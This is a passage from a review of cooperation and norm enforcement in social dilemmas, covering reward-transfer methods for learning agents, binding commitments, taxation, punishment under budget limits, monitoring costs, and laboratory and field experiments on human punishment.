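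This experiment doesn't test second-order free riding, because the only harvester can't leave it to someone else to reward the cleaner. Yang and colleagues report that LIO also works in an Escape Room with five players, three of whom must pull the lever. That leaves two players who could reward them, but either could compensate all three with a total of little more than 3 and still gain from the 10 at the door. A harvester would need others to contribute if its share of the benefit were smaller than the reward needed to get the cleaner to clean.

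An agent that can reward its partner can also gain an advantage over it. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. The pair's joint reward ended near −3, compared with −2 if both had cooperated. Recipients in LIO cannot refuse a reward, and the researchers leave open how to prevent agents from using incentives to exploit others.

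Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that LIO is sensitive to the size of the rewards. They changed the scale of the payoffs during training without changing which choices were selfish. LIO's cooperation declined in most of their games, because incentives large enough for the old payoffs could be too small for the new ones.

Their alternative, DRIVE, calculates payments from the agents' current rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours, and they reply with the difference between their own average reward and the reported one. Both sides then adjust their rewards by this difference. If a defector earns 4 from a cooperator that earns 0, the exchange leaves the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 4. The payments grow and shrink with the rewards, and DRIVE maintained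 cooperation under all four patterns of change the researchers tried, apart from brief dips in one.

This kind of exchange suits games in which all agents should behave alike, as in all of Altmann and colleagues' tests. If one agent should clean and another should harvest, the exchange would give the reward for harvesting to the cleaner and leave the harvester with no reason to harvest. DRIVE also assumes that agents report their rewards truthfully and accept the adjustment. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalise agents that have done nothing wrong.

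### Committing a share of reward in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, let players agree before the game to pass on a fixed share of whatever they earn. They then calculate the smallest share that makes cooperation the best choice for everyone. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner 0. If each player keeps a share k of its own reward and passes the rest to the other, a player's final payoffs are:

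| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3k + 3(1 − k) = 3 | 0k + 4(1 − k) = 4 − 4k |
| Defect | 4k + 0(1 − k) = 4k | 1k + 1(1 − k) = 1 |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 4k against a cooperator, and when 4 − 4k ≥ 1 against a defector. Both conditions simplify to k ≤ 3/4. Players are indifferent at k = 3/4 and strictly prefer to cooperate when k is lower. For example, if k is 0.7, a player gets 2.8 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1.2 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector.

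The threshold depends on the fact that defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. If each player keeps three-quarters of its own reward and receives a quarter of its partner's, the defector keeps 0.75 of its gain and loses 0.75 through its share in the partner's loss. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel and each player still ends with 3.

A promise to share would have this effect only if it was binding. Otherwise, each player would do better to keep its whole reward once its partner had cooperated, so neither could count on a share and both would defect. A binding commitment also gives each player a stake in the other's success while both are still deciding what to do, whereas the gifts in Wang and colleagues' game reach the recipient whatever it does.

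Something still has to enforce the commitment. Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, smart contracts that make payments automatically, and programs that play for the agents and can inspect one another beforehand. Their calculation does not include the cost of any of these, so it treats enforcement as a problem outside the game.

The players also have to want the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 with it and 1 without it, so both should sign if it takes effect only when both have signed. In the game of chicken, however, a player that expects the other to give way can earn 4 without an agreement and only 3 with one, so it may refuse.

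A player can even gain by committing alone. Suppose only one player in the prisoner's dilemma promises to share slightly more than a third of its reward. The partner then does better by cooperating whatever the first player does, and the first player does best by defecting. The first player keeps about 2.67 and the partner receives about 1.33, so both do better than under mutual defection, but their total is 4 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. LIO agents reached a similar result with ordinary learners.

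#### Larger groups and different roles

Equal sharing becomes much more demanding as the group grows. If each cooperator gives up 1 and creates benefits of 3 that the other players share equally, then in a group of n players each can keep at most

3/(n + 2)

That is 60 per cent with three players, 25 per cent with ten and less than 3 per cent with 100. But if each player's cooperation benefits only one particular player, the player that benefits can give a quarter of its reward directly to its helper and keep the rest, however large the group is. For a similar reason, payments from hunters to the cleaner of their own ground are likely to work better than a fund that the whole settlement shares.

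For other games, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. It maximizes the smallest share that any player keeps, while the constraints ensure that no player can gain by defecting, whatever the others choose. The number of constraints grows from 5,120 with ten players to more than ten million with twenty.

The guarantee that equal sharing can work holds only if every additional cooperator helps the group. Many necessary roles don't meet this condition. For example, a second cleaner adds nothing if the ground is already clean. Willis and colleagues include a three-player game in which the group does best when exactly two players cooperate. Each cooperator then earns 1.5 and the third player earns 4. If all three keep 60 per cent of their reward and share the rest equally, any pair of cooperators is stable, but the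 players have no way of knowing which two should cooperate.

If the players agree in advance who takes which role, unequal transfers can make the agreed role the best choice for each of them. In the arrangement that lets players keep the most of their own reward, each keeps 3/11 of it. The two cooperators then end with about 2.95 each and the third player with about 1.09. Cooperating earns less than the other role before the transfers, but more after them.

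Equal sharing may also be a poor signal for agents that learn by trial and error. If neighbours all shared half their reward equally, each would learn from the same total reward as Yaman and colleagues' half-altruists, who did worse than agents under the evolved norms.

Contracts that pay for particular behaviour could give a clearer signal. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) add such contracts to games between learning agents. They prove that if agents observe everything and can choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is best for the group. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy remains its best reply at every point in the game. Learning to use contracts proved harder than the theory suggests, so they also developed a training method that led to high total rewards. Willis and colleagues object that agents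 may have to specify payments for a great many actions and situations, while their own method needs only one decision before play begins.

### Redistribution by a central planner

A tax can create the same incentives as these commitments without the players' agreement. If a government takes half of each player's reward in the prisoner's dilemma and divides the proceeds equally, each player ends up with three-quarters of its own reward and a quarter of the other's, which is the threshold for cooperation.

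*The AI Economist* (2021), by Zheng and colleagues, studies taxes in a simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The planner that sets the tax brackets is also a reinforcement learner, adjusting the taxes while the agents adjust to them. Agents differ in building skill, which determines how much they earn from a house. In one example with four agents, one specialised in building and the other three in gathering, according to their skill. Gatherers can sell their materials to builders, so gathering, unlike cleaning, can earn them money.

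Taxes could affect who builds, because they change what each role pays. Suppose an agent can earn 100 by building or 60 by gathering, but building takes extra effort that it counts as a loss of 30. Without taxes, it builds. A 50 per cent tax on income above 60 cuts building's income advantage from 40 to 20, so the agent gathers instead. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, who builds and who gathers depends on skill. With both four and ten agents, the taxes that the planner learned did better than the alternatives on total welfare and on a combined measure of equality and productivity. But these gains could come from changes in how much agents work or how evenly they share income, so they don't show that the taxes made any agent switch roles.

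According to *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024), the planner sees what each agent owns but not its building skill, so it cannot tax skill directly and has to influence roles through what agents earn and own. Agents also learned to game the taxes.

The agents all share one set of learned parameters, which also makes it easier for them to specialise. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that because of this sharing, when two agents discover how to trade, the others can immediately do the same. Builders and gatherers are copies of one learner that act differently because their skills and circumstances differ. The cleaner and harvester in Yang and colleagues' experiment learned separately and came to fill different roles even though they had the same design.

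## What happens when agents cannot afford to enforce a norm

In most models of punishment, agents can punish as often as they like if they accept a lower reward. Real agents may run out of what they need to punish, such as food, battery power or time. A group can then fail to enforce a norm even though all its members are willing to.

### Axelrod's norms game

In Axelrod's 1986 norms game, each player has several chances per round to defect. A player who defects gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Any player who notices can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. A player's boldness is the probability that it defects when it has the chance, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defector it notices. Players with high scores leave more copies of themselves, with small random changes to these two traits.

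Defecting brings a net loss once a player expects more than one punishment for every three defections. But punishers lose 2 points each time they punish and gain no more from the deterrence than anyone else, so vengefulness slowly declines and boldness recovers. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, reports that two of Axelrod's five runs ended with nearly everyone defecting and almost nobody punishing. Defection was still low in the other three when they stopped, but Axelrod concluded that the norm collapses permanently once vengefulness becomes rare.

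Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players can also punish anyone who spares a defector. As before, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the punished player's by 9. A player therefore does better to punish a defector if it expects to be punished more than twice for every nine defectors it spares. In every run with the metanorm, vengefulness stayed high and defection almost disappeared.

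This success depends on a simplification in Axelrod's model, which used a player's vengefulness both for punishing defectors and for punishing those who spare them, although players lose nothing by failing to punish the sparers. When Sobkowicz separated the two traits in a population where everyone could see everyone else, the average willingness to punish sparers fell to zero. Occasional mutants who did punish them still influenced the outcome, because each could punish sparers anywhere in the population.

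### A cap on spending

*Norm Establishment Constrained by Limited Resources* (Mahmoud, Miles and colleagues, 2015) and *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment* (Mahmoud, Miles and Luck, 2016) limit the resources agents can use in the metanorm game. Both keep Axelrod's single trait for both kinds of punishment, so their agents already have a reason to enforce the norm. The agents learn from their own results instead of copying one another. Each becomes bolder after a round in which it gained more from defecting than it lost in penalties, and more vengeful after a round in which it lost more by sparing defectors than by punishing them.

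Every agent starts each round with a full enforcement budget, however badly the group is doing. Punishing a defector or a sparer uses 2 units, and an agent with fewer than 2 units left cannot punish.

In the main experiments, 1,000 agents stood in a ring and saw only their nearest neighbours. With budgets of 6, 8 and 12, the norm held when agents had up to 6, 8 and 12 neighbours respectively, and collapsed when they had more. In each case, an agent needed a large enough budget to punish half its neighbours once per round.

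The total budget was large enough to make defection unprofitable. With 12 units, each agent can punish six times per round. Each also has four chances to defect, so even if everyone always defected, the group could punish each defection an average of 1.5 times. A defector would then lose an average of 13.5 per defection, far more than the 3 it gains.

Agents waste money by punishing the same defection many times. If a defector has 16 neighbours and all of them punish the same defection, the defector loses 144, although a single penalty of 9 would have been enough. At that rate, the whole group can punish only 375 of 4,000 possible defections, and about two agents in three get through the round unpunished. Punishing agents who spare defectors uses up still more money. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that if four neighbours see a defection and all spare the defector, 16 further punishments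 can follow.

Making penalties very large does not make up for imposing them rarely. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues describe a version of the learning rule in which boldness changes by at most a seventh per round. One very large penalty therefore cannot outweigh several rounds of profitable defection.

When agents had a budget of 12 units and 16 neighbours, boldness and vengefulness both ended high, a combination that is unstable when budgets are unlimited. Early in each round, agents could still punish those who spared defectors, which kept vengefulness high. Later they had no budget left to punish anyone, so vengefulness no longer lowered their rewards and they had no reason to become less vengeful.

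Enforcement was even harder when agents had unequal numbers of neighbours. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a network in which five of the 1,000 agents were hubs with very many neighbours, while most others had between two and four. The hubs did much of the punishing and used up their budgets first. The norm failed at every budget from 2 to 20, and further runs suggested that agents would need a budget of at least 50.

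### Deciding whom to punish and how hard

Mahmoud and colleagues then let agents vary the size of each punishment. In a first version, the penalty depends only on how often the target has defected before. Their improved version also takes account of the budget and of the other neighbours the agent may have to punish:

1. The agent works out what share of each neighbour's remembered decisions were defections.
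2. It divides the target's share by the average share among all its neighbours.
3. It divides its available budget by the number of neighbours, which gives a standard amount.
4. It multiplies the standard amount by the ratio from step 2 and spends the result on punishing the target.

Suppose an agent has 12 units and 16 neighbours, so the standard amount is 0.75 units per neighbour. If its neighbours defect 40 per cent of the time on average, it spends 1.5 units on one that defects 80 per cent of the time and 0.375 units on one that defects 20 per cent of the time. Each unit takes 4 points from the target, so the milder punishment takes 1.5 points, less than the 3 gained by defecting. It still deters because the target's other neighbours impose small penalties too.

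| How agents punish | Norm in the ring with a budget of 12 | Smallest budget that worked in the network with hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | with up to 12 neighbours | about 50 |
| Penalty depends on the target's record | only with relatively few neighbours | 10 |
| Penalty also depends on the budget and the other neighbours | at every size tested, from 4 to 18 neighbours | 4 |

The improvement comes from dividing the budget into smaller punishments that reach more defectors. It does not come from a larger effect per unit spent, since the adjustable penalties take 4 points from the target per unit and a fixed penalty takes 4.5.

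When defection is rare, the formula can concentrate all of an agent's punishment on one neighbour. If only one of 16 neighbours has ever defected, its share is 16 times the average, so the agent spends its entire budget on punishing it, whether it has defected once or many times. This protects an established norm, but it conflicts with the researchers' aim of punishing habitual defectors more harshly than agents that usually comply. It also leaves the agent with nothing to punish a second offender in the same round.

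### When agents know too little

Agents that have the means to punish can still choose the wrong penalty. In work by Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, agents request services from partners anywhere in a network, and there is no cap on spending. If a provider defects, only its customer can punish it. The agents on the route between the two can see what happened and punish a customer who does nothing.

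The customer sets the penalty by multiplying the number of defections it remembers by the share of the provider's decisions that were defections. A customer that has met a provider once and seen it defect therefore imposes a penalty of 1, although defecting earned the provider 3. Most partners had rarely met, so penalties were usually too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. Boldness and vengefulness both stayed high, as they did when agents ran out of money.

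The researchers then had customers ask the agents along the route what they remembered. If those agents had each seen the provider defect eight times out of eight, their average view would be 8. The customer averages that with its own view of 1 and imposes a penalty of 4.5. With this change, penalties exceeded the gains from defection and boldness fell sharply. The result assumes that agents always report honestly and that asking uses no resources.

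A price per sanction, a cap on spending and limited sight of others thus hinder enforcement in different ways:

| Limit | What goes wrong | What helped in these models |
|---|---|---|
| Price per sanction | Agents lose by punishing and become less willing to do it | Punishing those who spare defectors |
| Cap on total spending | Willing agents run out before they reach most defectors | Smaller penalties, spread over more defectors |
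| Limited sight of others | Willing agents with money miss offences or misjudge the penalty | Information from other witnesses |

A larger budget would not have told the customers more about the providers, and better information would not have refilled an empty budget. The number of neighbours can also have opposite effects. In Sobkowicz's model, only the first agent to notice an offence punishes it, so neighbours cannot waste money by all punishing the same defector. If each of N neighbours notices with probability v, and the penalty is P, a defector loses on average

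P × (1 − (1 − v)^N)

With P at 20 and v at 0.2, this is 13.4 for an agent with five neighbours and 19.8 for one with 20. More neighbours strengthen deterrence here, but they made it fail when every witness used part of a small budget to punish.

### When the hunters have nothing to give

Mahmoud and colleagues' agents get a new budget each round even if everyone is defecting. In the settlement that Yaman and colleagues simulate, agents sanction others using what they have just earned, so their budget for enforcing a norm shrinks when the norm fails. The following sequence is a deduction from the rules of their model, not a result they reported.

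In the version where waste is full and attacks are certain, a cleaner whose neighbours are seven hunters and a soldier earns 3.99 per step if each hunter pays it 0.57, as in one of the norms from the moderate version. If the soldier tries another role for one step and no other soldier is near, attackers take every hunter's catch, nobody can pay the cleaner, and its estimate of the value of cleaning falls from 3.99 to 3.59. If it values its next-best role at 3, it keeps cleaning. If the hunters lose everything for three steps in a row, the estimate drops to 2.91 and the cleaner switches roles.

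Waste then builds up wherever no other cleaner is close enough to stop it. At first the hunters could still pay a new cleaner, because they can afford 0.57 until waste has destroyed about nine-tenths of a catch of 6. After that, payments stop abruptly, since an agent that cannot pay in full pays nothing. Any agent that then tries cleaning earns no reward and learns to avoid it. Soldiers go unpaid for the same reason, and the hunters' estimates for hunting also fall.

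How long the loss lasts depends on its cause. A new soldier protects its neighbours' catch in the same step, so they can reward it at once if they are still hunting. Waste is harder to recover from if cleaners cannot remove what has already built up, as the model's formula implies. In that case, hunters would earn nothing for the rest of their lifetime wherever waste had reached its maximum of 6, even if other agents cleaned. If the program lets cleaners remove waste, one agent exploring the role could restart the rewards, provided enough of its neighbours still hunted together.

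As Yaman and colleagues stress, the rules outlast such a collapse, but the agents' estimates do not recover automatically when hunters have food again. If an agent has given up cleaning and explores a tenth of the time by picking one of the four roles at random, it will try cleaning only about once in 40 steps. Groups still did well on average under most of the evolved norms, so lasting collapses were probably uncommon. The search would also have tended to reject norms that often led to them.

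### The cost of watching

Enforcers have to find out who broke the norm before they can punish anyone. Watching for violations reduces their payoff even when everyone complies and there is no one to punish. Sobkowicz models this by deducting from each agent's payoff for its vigilance, whether or not anyone defects. He varied the deduction for full vigilance while keeping the penalty for neglecting vigilance at 3. With a deduction of 2, agents stayed fairly vigilant, and defection was rare unless the gain from it was nearly as large as the penalty for defecting. With a deduction of 5, agents watched less, and many defected even when the gain was far smaller than that penalty.

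*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes paying agents in tokens to monitor one another. In its example, users want to post content on a website, and some of that content breaks the rules. Publishing a post gives its author a utility of 1 and costs one token. Another user can volunteer to check the post, which takes some effort, but earns tokens only by finding a violation. The site then discards the post, so nobody has to collect a fine from users who could leave and return under another name.

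Suppose first that violations are accidental and make up a share b of all posts. The reward for finding one is 1/b tokens, so if b is 0.2, a checker earns 5 tokens for about one post in five, an average of one token per check. Tokens have no value in themselves, but users need them to post, so they volunteer to check whenever they hold fewer than a certain number. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough users and they are patient enough, checkers can catch every violation and nobody can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently. However, it is also stable for nobody to check anything.

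Perfect enforcement is impossible when users break the rules on purpose. If checkers caught every violation, users would stop breaking the rules. Checkers would then have nothing to find, so they would stop looking, and users would benefit from breaking the rules again. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents faced a similar problem because they gained less from punishing defectors as defectors became rarer.

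The site can still keep violations rare. If a bad post is worth κ to its author when it gets through, and a good one is worth 1, checking a share 1 − 1/κ of posts makes good and bad posts equally attractive to the author. With κ at 2, the site checks half of all posts. But checkers also need a reason to keep checking, so the site needs a small, steady supply of violations. If it wants 1 per cent of posts to be bad, it sets the reward for finding one at 100 tokens. It checks more often when violations rise above that rate and less often when they fall below it.

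The system also needs the right number of tokens. Users often have too few to post if the total is too low, and nobody volunteers to check if everyone already has enough. Alechina and colleagues keep the total constant by transferring tokens between users. A user who posts gives its token to a randomly chosen user, and a randomly chosen user with enough tokens rewards the successful checker. In their simulations, 1,000 users with an average of two tokens each were enough to keep the distribution of tokens close to the theoretical prediction.

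This arrangement reverses the problem in the settlement. There, agents with no reward cannot help to enforce the norm. On the website, users who are short of tokens do the enforcing, because checking takes effort and no tokens. The effort is still a real cost, and it may exceed the benefit. In the case of accidental violations, checking makes the system as a whole better off only if the harm from each violation exceeds

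1 + α/b

where α is the cost of checking one post. If α is 0.1, the harm must exceed 1.5 when a fifth of posts break the rules, but 11 when only one in a hundred does.

### Punishing hardest where most people cooperate

Enforcers can also lose less of their own payoff by choosing where to punish severely. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) place defectors, contributors who never punish and two kinds of punisher on a grid. Agents play in overlapping groups of five and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Ordinary punishers give up a fixed amount of payoff to fine each defector in their group. The other kind doubles both that amount and the fine in some groups.

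The researchers compare two rules for when punishers double the punishment: when at least half the group contributes, or when less than half does. A punisher normally loses 0.4 for each defector it punishes. If it doubles the punishment, it loses 0.8 in a group with one defector, but 3.2 when the other four members all defect. The punisher therefore loses most from severe punishment when defectors are common, and the remaining defectors still exploit any defector who starts to contribute.

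When contributions were multiplied by 2.5, defectors lost their dominance at a basic fine of about 0.46 if punishers doubled their fines in cooperative groups, and about 0.54 if they doubled them in uncooperative ones. Under the first, more effective rule, severe punishers gathered along the borders between contributors and defectors. Each defector who began contributing could make neighbouring groups cooperative, and the punishers then doubled their fines there too. Under the second rule, severe punishers lost much of their payoff punishing defectors and nearly died out, leaving ordinary punishers to impose most of the fines.

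Lee and colleagues describe the difference of about 15 per cent as a saving over uniform punishment, but both figures come from populations with the two kinds of punisher. The difference is also in the basic fine, not in what the punishers gave up to impose it. At a basic fine of 0.46, punishers who double the fine in cooperative groups impose 0.92 and give up twice as much as usual. The gap also depends on the starting arrangement. When the simulation began with solid blocks of each type, the less effective rule needed a fine of only about 0.51.

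Like Mahmoud and colleagues' method, this approach concentrates punishment where defectors are the exception. Their method punishes the worst offenders most heavily, but its formula compares each offender with its neighbours. When all neighbours defect equally often, each gets only a small share of the punisher's budget, while a lone defector among cooperators can get all of it.

Targeting cannot sustain cooperation when the price of punishing is too high and cooperation depends on punishment. When contributions were multiplied by 2.5, neither of Lee and colleagues' rules could sustain cooperation once the basic price rose above about 0.7. Cooperation could survive without punishment when the multiplier was 4. In examples at a basic price of 0.9, both rules left populations split almost equally between contributors and defectors, with few or no punishers.

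## Experiments and field studies with people

Simulated agents usually punish only if a programmer has made punishing rewarding or compulsory, but many people punish when it is neither. Economists have measured this in laboratory games for more than thirty years, and some have run the same games with farmers and fishers. Most of these studies measure how much people contribute to a common pot or take from a shared resource, not which role they choose. Participants all have the same task, so the results are only indirect evidence about poorly rewarded roles like cleaning.

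### Punishing with nothing to gain

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; published as an article in 2000) describes the experiment that many later ones follow. In the main sessions, 112 students played the public goods game with the group size, tokens and returns from the earlier example, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members at random after every round.

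Each punishment point takes a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first point costs the punisher 1 token, but the price per point rises, and giving someone ten points costs 30 tokens. Three points take 13.2 tokens from the lone free rider in that example, more than the 12 he gained by free riding. Those three points cost 4 tokens if one person assigns them all, or 3 tokens in total if each contributor assigns one.

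If everyone cared only about money, nobody would pay to punish, and the chance to do so would make no difference. In fact, average contributions out of 20 tokens differed greatly:

| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

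In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the people in groups with fixed membership contributed everything. In groups with changing membership, contributions remained scattered between 0 and 20, probably because strangers had no shared history on which to base a standard.

Members of the changing groups had a tiny chance of meeting again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no two people met twice. The results were similar, which suggests that people did not punish simply to improve how their partners would treat them later. In another experiment, in 2002, each unit spent on punishment took three from the target. Cooperation again rose over time with punishment and fell without it, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*.

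Fehr and Gächter think that people punish because free riding makes them angry. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their anger at 5.7 on average, compared with 3.8 when the others had contributed between 3 and 7. These hypothetical answers are weak evidence of the players' motives, but they fit the players' behavior, since people who fell further below the others' average received more punishment. Anger would give people a private motive to punish, much like the bonuses that designers build into learning agents.

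People also reacted to the possibility of punishment before they had experienced it. In groups that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it. The settlement's agents could not react in advance, because they learn how much reward a role brings only by taking it. Fehr and Gächter object to learning models with purely selfish players for the same reason. People who expect a sanction may therefore change roles sooner than such agents would.

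### When punishment repays its cost

A group can contribute more and still earn less if it loses too much to punishment. In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it. Groups that kept the same members earned more with punishment from the fourth round, but groups whose members changed needed nine rounds to do so. By the last round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20 per cent in the lasting groups and 10 per cent in the changing ones.

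Even these gains were much smaller than the contributions made possible. Without the costs of punishment, the lasting groups' contributions in the last round with punishment would have earned them about 41 per cent more than they earned in the last round without it. Those costs used up about half of this gain in the lasting groups and about two-thirds of the equivalent gain in the changing groups.

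In *Peer punishment across payoff equivalent public good and common pool resource experiments*, Kingsley (2015) tested punishment in four-person games where each player divides 50 units between a private account and a group account. The group does best if each player puts 25 units in the group account, rather than all 50. Selfish players put in 10 when the game is a public good and 40 when it is a common-pool resource, such as a fishery that anyone can overuse. In both versions, each player earns 112.5 per round if everyone puts in 25, and 90 if everyone plays selfishly.

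Punishment moved behaviour towards the best outcome in both versions, but average earnings fell from $20.64 to $19.01 in the first and from $20.54 to $17.25 in the second. Better cooperation added only about 55 cents per person before subtracting the cost of punishment. That cost was about four times the gain in the first version and seven times the gain in the second.

These groups had little to gain from better cooperation. Without punishment, players in the public good version contributed 17.2 units on average. If everyone had contributed that amount, each would have earned about 106 per round, close to the maximum of 112.5. In Fehr and Gächter's game, by contrast, groups that stayed together without punishment ended with about 22 tokens each, when full cooperation would have given them 32. Punishment is thus more likely to bring a net gain where cooperation would otherwise collapse. By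 the same reasoning, it is worth a filthy neighbourhood spending more to get its first cleaner than to get a second.

In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied how much punishers paid and how much their targets lost, with an unusually broad range of participants. Cooperation lasted only when punishers paid little and their targets lost a lot. So although people are willing to punish, they still face the limit that Lee and colleagues found in their simulations, where cooperation that relied on punishment failed once punishing took too much from the punisher.

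A punisher can also recover the cost if the group stays together. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, members of such groups who were punished after keeping some of their tokens contributed more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. An increase of that size returns 1.84 tokens to every other member in each round that it lasts, so someone who spent only 1 or 2 tokens on punishment would soon recover them.

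Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that much of the experimental evidence for costly punishment comes from situations like this, where punishers can expect to profit. The expected profit does not remove second-order free riding, and it cannot explain why people punished strangers they would never meet again.

The longer a group stays together, the more rounds its members have to recover what they spent on punishment. Kingsley concludes from earlier research that punishment is more effective over longer periods, at least when its targets cannot punish back, a condition for which he cites Engelmann and Nikiforakis's *In the long-run we are all dead* (2015). Many experiments make retaliation difficult. Fehr and Gächter, for example, told players how much punishment they had received but not who had imposed it. Neighbours who live and work together can seldom hide who punished whom,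 so a long future may also give them more time for feuds.

### How other people's behaviour affects punishment

Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), in *Conditional punishment*, studied how people adjust punishment to what is normal around them. In an online experiment, 999 participants played a prisoner's dilemma once, in pairs. Two cooperators earned 18 points each and two defectors 16 each, while a lone defector earned 25 and their partner 9. Participants could spend up to 10 points on punishing a partner who defected, and each point spent took 3 from the partner.

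Participants decided how much to spend in each of several possible situations. For about half of them, the situations differed in how much earlier players of the game had cooperated, and for the rest, in how much earlier players had punished. The earlier players had no effect on anyone's payoff, so participants had no material reason to consider them.

In the two halves of the experiment, 64 and 55 per cent of participants punished in at least one situation. Some of them spent the same amount on punishment in every situation. Others, whom Li and colleagues call norm enforcers, spent an average of 1.6 points when almost nobody else had cooperated and 6.3 when almost everyone had. A third group, conformist punishers, spent about 0.8 points when earlier players had not punished at all and 6.5 when they had punished as heavily as possible.

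The norm enforcers resemble the more effective punishers in Lee and colleagues' simulations, who doubled their fines in cooperative groups. The conformists behave like Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, which receive a bonus for punishing what the group punishes. The experiment supports building such a tendency into some agents but not all.

Many people punished more than deterrence required. Defecting against a cooperator earns 7 extra points, and a punisher could cancel that gain by spending 3. Among cooperators who punished equally in every situation, the most common choice was to spend 8, which leaves each player with 1 point and reduces the pair's total from 34 to 2. Li and colleagues suggest that they wanted to remove the defector's advantage over them. Such heavy penalties could be useful among players who imitate one another, but otherwise they are wasteful.

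To explore the long-term effects, Li and colleagues built a model in which agents cooperate if they believe that more than half of the population would punish defection. Conditional punishers act when they think that more than half of the others cooperate, or that more than half punish. If mistakes are very rare and everyone can observe the whole population, cooperation prevails in the long run when

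share of unconditional punishers + ½ × share of conditional punishers > ½

If 30 per cent punish unconditionally, more than 40 per cent must be conditional punishers. That total of more than 70 per cent exceeds the share of participants who ever punished in the experiment. The comparison is rough because the thresholds of one half are assumptions, but it suggests that a norm may need more unconditional punishers than some groups have.

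### When people punish cooperators

In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants could punish only defectors. Other experiments allow antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who cooperate more than others. How often people do this is the strongest evidence against relying on peers to enforce useful norms.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared students in 16 cities in 2008. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, players began by contributing between 8 and 14 of their 20 tokens, but without punishment contributions fell to about 5. When students could pay one token to take three from someone else, some in every city did so. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, they mostly punished free riders. In others, including Muscat and Athens, they also punished generous contributors heavily, and punishment raised contributions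 much less. *The mixed impacts of peer punishments on common-pool resources* (Angelsen and Naime, 2024) cites a later experiment in Russia in which punishment did not raise contributions at all.

One likely motive for punishing contributors is revenge. Fehr and Gächter point out that a punished free rider may assume the contributors were responsible and retaliate in the next round. Others may punish contributors to get ahead of them. These students gave up money to punish contributors, whereas Schmid and colleagues' agents profited from doing so.

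This casts doubt on Yaman and colleagues' assumption that everyone applies the same sanctions, because some people in a real group may penalise cleaners whatever the group's norm is.

### Forest users in Brazil, Indonesia and Peru

Angelsen and Naime studied this problem with 720 people who use forests, 240 in each of three countries. Groups of six shared an imaginary forest of 60 plots. Members earned 10 points for each plot they cleared for farming, and every member earned 4 points for each plot left standing, as a payment for conservation. A member who cleared a plot therefore gained a net 6 points, while the other five lost 20 in total. Each member earned 240 points per round if nobody cleared anything, but only 156 if everyone cleared six plots.

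In one six-round stage, participants saw how much each group member had cleared and could spend 10 points to take 30 from someone, which cancelled the gain from clearing five plots. Groups punished 14.4 times on average, and 64 per cent of these punishments went to people who had cleared more than the group average. This was not much better than chance, since random punishment would have hit such people nearly half the time.

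A person who was punished once after clearing more plots than average cleared about one plot fewer in the next round than would otherwise be expected. Someone who was punished once despite clearing less than average cleared about half a plot more. Each punishment destroyed 40 points, including what the punisher paid, while each plot saved was worth 14 points per round to the group. When the person punished had cleared more than average, the group therefore recovered those points only if the effect lasted three rounds. At the average rate of 2.4 punishments per round, a group had to save about seven plots per round to break even.

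Angelsen and Naime also compared how people punished with how much they had cleared before punishment was possible. The table shows percentages of all participants:

| Clearing in the first stage | Punished mostly high clearers | Punished mostly low clearers | Punished nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the group average | 26.1 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| More than the group average | 17.5 | 10.3 | 18.2 |

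About 40 per cent of both low and high clearers never punished anyone. As in Weber and colleagues' experiment, people who refused to cooperate were not especially likely to refuse to punish. The two groups differed more in whom they punished than in whether they punished. Some of that difference would arise even if everyone punished at random, because a high clearer has fewer other high clearers to punish.

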